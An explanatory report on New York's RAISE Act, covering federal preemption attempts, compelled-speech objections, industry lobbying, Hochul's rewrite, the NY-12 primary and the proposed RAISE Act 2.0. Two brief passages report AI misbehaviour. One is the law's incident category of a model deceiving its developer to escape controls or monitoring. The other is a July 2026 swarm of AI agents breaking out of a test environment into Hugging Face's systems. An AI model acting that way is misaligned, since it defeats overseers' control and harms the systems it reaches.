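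When Tech Brew asked Bores whether the patchwork of state laws was a real problem, he answered "Yes" and said a federal bill would often be the best solution. He said that having 50 sets of rules forever would be "not good", and that it would be "a failure" if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he argued that states can try out policies and discard the bad ones, and that Congress is slow. In 2023, Congress passed 27 laws, while New York passed 774.

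Those figures exaggerate the difference, because a single act of Congress can run to thousands of pages, while many state laws deal with small or local matters. Bores also said that New York regularly lets laws expire and renews them, but the RAISE Act as passed had no expiry date. Still, the legislature rewrote the act within ten months of passing it, which suggests that a state can correct an AI law quickly.

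### Federal attempts to block state laws

Republicans in Congress had already proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models in May 2025, which would have ended the patchwork of state laws. In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), a joint statement of 12 May, the RAISE Act's sponsors called the ban a "10-year regulatory vacuum" and wrote, "This is not innovation; it's abdication." Their position was consistent with Bores's later support for a federal law, because he wanted Congress to replace state rules with a national standard, and they thought this proposal would only leave a gap.

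After the ban on state AI laws failed, House Republican leaders considered adding a new version to the annual defense bill in November 2025, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the think tank Center for American Progress. They later dropped it, the news story *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported.

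President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. DWT still thought the RAISE Act could be a "prime target" for the administration.

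Only Congress or a court can settle the matter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Jung concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would need support from both parties. Jung works at TechFreedom, which had signed the coalition letter against Bores's bill.

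Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the amended RAISE Act does, and Trahan's office named the act as one of the laws the bill was aimed at.

The bill also shows that a national rule can be strict, so a trade group that wants both uniform and light rules may have to choose between them. It would require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the same requirement the coalition had attacked in New York. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

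By late November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the RAISE Act. Democrats were about to take control of the House, and Trahan had proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that state laws "more protective" than the federal one would remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. Bores had asked for something similar, a national minimum that states could exceed. The change would also preserve some of the patchwork of state laws and require someone to decide which ones were more protective.

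### Compelled speech

NetChoice's last objection was based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. NetChoice argued that requiring developers to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm" compels speech. It cited its own case against California, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that making businesses give opinions about the potential harms of their websites compels speech.

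The Ninth Circuit precedent helps NetChoice, but it does not bind federal courts in New York, which is in a different circuit. The laws also have different requirements. A developer that describes its security measures and test procedures is mostly stating facts about its own product, and courts generally give governments more leeway to require factual disclosures from businesses. Deciding whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk" involves more judgment, so a developer would have a stronger case against having to publish that decision.

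Another New York law may provide an earlier test. The social media company X has sued over the state's "Stop Hiding Hate" Act, which requires platforms to report on how they moderate content. X calls the law's reporting rules "a carbon copy" of rules that California agreed not to enforce after losing in the Ninth Circuit, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*. Reports about hate speech touch on political opinion far more directly than reports about stolen model weights, so a win for X might not help AI developers.

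If a court had struck down the publication duties in the passed bill, a severability clause would have kept the rest in force, including the ban on dangerous releases. The rewrite that industry wanted left more of the law open to NetChoice's objection, because the amended version consists mainly of duties to publish and report.

Nobody appears to have sued over the RAISE Act so far. In its November 2026 account of the preemption fight, Broadband Breakfast described lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, but those concerned Colorado's AI law, which the state replaced before any court had ruled.

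## The campaign for a veto and the law that resulted

### Six months of lobbying

The bill passed in June 2025 but did not reach Hochul until December (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025), which left six months for lobbying. NetChoice and CCIA asked for a veto within a week of the vote. Transformer reported that the Chamber of Progress also wrote to Hochul, complaining that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that by August, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a California firm that invests in very young startups, were backing a lobbying push for a veto. In December, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their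 New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act.

The American Innovators Network's spending is the best documented. Transformer found state records of its lobbying contracts, worth more than $250,000. In one of them, the firm J Strategies offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to speak up, circulating petitions and posting on social media. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the act and between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads. The Google ads appeared more than 6 million times and the Facebook ads about 2 million times. Some of the Facebook ads supplied a form letter to the governor. If the network paid its contracts in full, it spent about $370,000 or more in total, though some of that money went to fighting other New York bills.

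The AI Alliance joined the campaign late. Its ads, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", began on 23 November and cost between $17,000 and $25,000, according to The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. The Alliance's members include New York University and Cornell, although the bill exempted universities doing academic research.

Both camps also raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which cited The New York Times. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC.

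### Hochul's proposal and the deal

On 9 December, Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with near-verbatim text from California's SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source who described the message as "Take it or leave it." Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, so a veto looked likely if she refused to compromise.

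One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, because the largest developers already had to follow the same rules in California. That slightly overstates the similarity, since New York's attorney general would have gained the power to punish violations, which matters if California's does not act.

Another source complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook" by dropping the clause on knowledge distillation, which the sponsors had written with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. But even the bill as passed would have imposed duties on DeepSeek only once its own compute costs on frontier models exceeded $100 million.

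The two sides settled within ten days, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December. They used a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. In this case, the changes would replace most of the bill. Legislators accepted California's text as the base and in return won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and gained a new oversight office, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They also secured a requirement that developers' safety plans explain how a company "handles" risks, where California's law has "approaches". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thought this change might make no practical difference.

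The sponsors introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The San Francisco Public Press had reported that the original act would take effect if she did not sign the amendment by 19 March. If that date was right, the stricter original act was in force for about a week.

| | Passed bill (June 2025) | Hochul's proposal (December 2025) | Amended law (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
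| Main duties fall on | Developers of a frontier model with over $100 million in total compute cost | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
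| Highest fine, first / later violation | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $1 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' most visible gain, but the amended law also narrows what a developer must report. The passed bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the amended law, the developer must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that he had worded the original clause to close the same loophole in California's law.

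The Public Press argued that the change turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". That is nearly right, but the definition Gluck sets out still includes one event that requires no injury, which is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk. The law therefore still provides some early warning when a model misbehaves, but no longer does so when someone steals one.

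The change in who is covered eases the rules for some developers and tightens them for others. A research company with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, avoids the main duties however much it spends. But the amended law sets no minimum training cost, so every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. A startup that trained such a model for $60 million would have had no duties under the passed bill, but has some under the amended law. In this respect the amended law is harder on small developers, although it is closer to what the industry wanted and followed months of warnings about startups.

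The amended law also contains duties that neither the bill the legislature passed nor California's law imposes. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that a large frontier developer must file a statement with the new office naming its main owners, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". This power could be the sponsors' most valuable gain, since the office could restore some of what they lost without another vote in the legislature. It could not easily restore the deployment ban, which is not a reporting or publication requirement.

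### How far lobbying caused the rewrite

Bores and Gounardes blamed pressure from the industry. While Hochul was deciding, Gounardes wrote on X that New York could either lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies", Fox News reported. He later told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had pressed hard during the talks, and joked that their texts and ads said the act "will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

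The rewrite went in the direction the industry wanted. Dayen, the editor of the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, pointed out that a Tech:NYC representative had asked for a bill closer to California's and that Hochul's draft matched that request. He also noted the fundraisers by Conway and Tech:NYC.

Money is a weak explanation because the bill's supporters raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul in one evening, about as much as the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts were worth. Dayen's own sources suggested that she had left the bill pending to collect money from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions, but this is a routine denial and weak evidence.

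Hochul may also have acted out of fear of a hostile campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors, released its first ad against Bores in the week Hochul sent her draft, months before his primary for Congress. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) Bores called the attack "a message to the governor", and a source who had seen her draft told Lapowsky that their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared her. The ad came too late to explain a complete rewrite that was ready the same week, but the super PAC had announced its plans against Bores in November, early enough to have influenced it.

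Hochul also had her own reasons. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection had some merit, and it resembled the complaint about vague definitions that Jack Clark of Anthropic had made in June. She also said that matching California would create a common benchmark while the federal government did nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute with no part in the lobbying, later described the law as harmonizing with existing rules rather than adding to a patchwork.

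Two facts suggest that lobbyists did not simply dictate the text. Most of the groups had asked for a veto and did not get one. Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources, but Hochul's draft ignored those preferences and went further than the group had asked.

Most likely, lobbying made the passed bill politically difficult to sign, and SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made alternative that another Democratic governor had already defended. The industry bears much of the responsibility for SB 53's text, because it had earlier helped weaken that bill in California. It is hard to tell how much Hochul's own judgment counted, because New York does not publish the negotiations over chapter amendments.

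### How the two sides received the law

Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing as a "positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul. Six months earlier, it had called the legislature's AI bills burdensome.

The American Innovators Network was less satisfied. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, it thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized the needs of "Little Tech", but worried that the law added to a patchwork of state rules "for small developers to navigate". The law will affect few small developers. Those that train models above 10^26 operations have some duties, but California already imposes most of them.

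"We defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill," Bores said in a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). He also argued that the deal had moved New York beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was only a first step. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country.

They had a case for calling the law the "strongest", because it has a faster reporting deadline than California's, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that can write rules. But California protects whistleblowers at AI companies and New York's law does not, so the answer depends on which provisions matter most. The deal was also a large retreat from the bill the legislature had passed. The San Francisco Public Press noted that the sponsors did not mention the coming rewrite in their press release on the day of the signing.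 Gounardes was franker in January, when he said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach, and that he was happy with the outcome but hoped to fix it later.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 primary

In October 2025, Bores had entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The super PAC Leading the Future made him its top target. It had raised over $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, where Bores once worked.

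Its leaders made the patchwork argument against Bores and also said that state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American progress and let China win the race for AI leadership. The first ad, from an affiliate called Think Big, said the act would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". By then Hochul was replacing most of the text the ad attacked.

Bores told CNBC in November that his opponents "don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever" (reported by Newsio, 2025). Leading the Future says Congress should set national standards, which Bores had called the best solution. He attacked his opponents' motives without answering their argument, as he had in June with his jibe about Andreessen Horowitz's hiring. He could fairly have asked which national standards the group would accept and why New York should wait for them.

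Other AI money supported Bores, including some from Anthropic, although its co-founder had criticized his bill as passed. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws without adequate national safeguards. Super PACs linked to the nonprofit then spent heavily for Bores, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded another pro-Bores super PAC, which spent $3.3 million.

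By primary day, Leading the Future's network had spent roughly $8 million against Bores, and AI-related spending in his favor had reached around $18 million, according to a Politico tally cited by City & State (2026). Fortune (2026) put the second figure at $19 million.

Bores still lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another State Assembly member, by 35.01% of the vote to 39.04% in an unofficial count with 94% of scanners reporting (PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026)).

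Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his win was not a verdict on it. Fortune reported that after winning, he pledged to pursue much the same agenda on AI and told the "two big AI companies" that he would take his cues from neither. He also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting him, according to Gothamist. The effect of the attack ads is uncertain, since WYSU judged that the flood of messages had mainly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field.

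The super PAC may have cared less about this seat than about influencing other politicians. Molly White, a researcher critical of the industry, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that such spending serves as a warning to other candidates who might support regulation. In his concession statement, Bores said that "AI oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race, but had learned how ready people were to push back. His figure is higher than the published tallies, and he did not mention the larger sum spent to help him.

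### The new office and the "RAISE Act 2.0"

Hochul publicly championed the law she had rewritten. On 21 September 2026 she appeared with Bores and Gounardes to announce the first full-time employee of the new oversight office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, was named deputy director, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state planned to start registering developers in November and to enforce the act from January 2027. The office will publish yearly reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. Hochul said the state could look into requiring an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. A White House official responded by objecting to a patchwork of state laws.

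By late October, Gounardes was trying to reverse concessions he had made. He and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0, which StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described on 6 November. It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing their models over three years. This restores a spending test, which would cover well-funded companies without products, but the threshold is high enough that opponents would find it very hard to repeat their old objection about startups.

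The bill would require the following:

- Examiners licensed by the state would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments.
- Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated, and would tell the state within 72 hours of a significant rise in risk.
- DIGIT could limit the computing that a developer uses for training or automated research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
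- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.

The bill introduced in March 2025 provided for outside review and a power to stop deployment, but the final amended law contained neither. The limit on computing is new and much more intrusive than anything in the first act. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

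Supporters of the stronger powers point to events since the first act passed. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a company's internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ben Snyder of Encode told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the incident had only a few days and limited access to company information. That is a better argument for independent examiners than the sponsors had in 2025, but the investors' earlier question about where to find enough qualified people is still unanswered.

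In early November, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. It is unclear whether the groups that fought the first act have objected to this one, but they remain active in Albany. On 20 November, Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that the platforms' output may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that NetChoice and other trade groups had lobbied against it on constitutional grounds. In her veto message, Hochul also cited possible constitutional problems and called the bill "inflexible".
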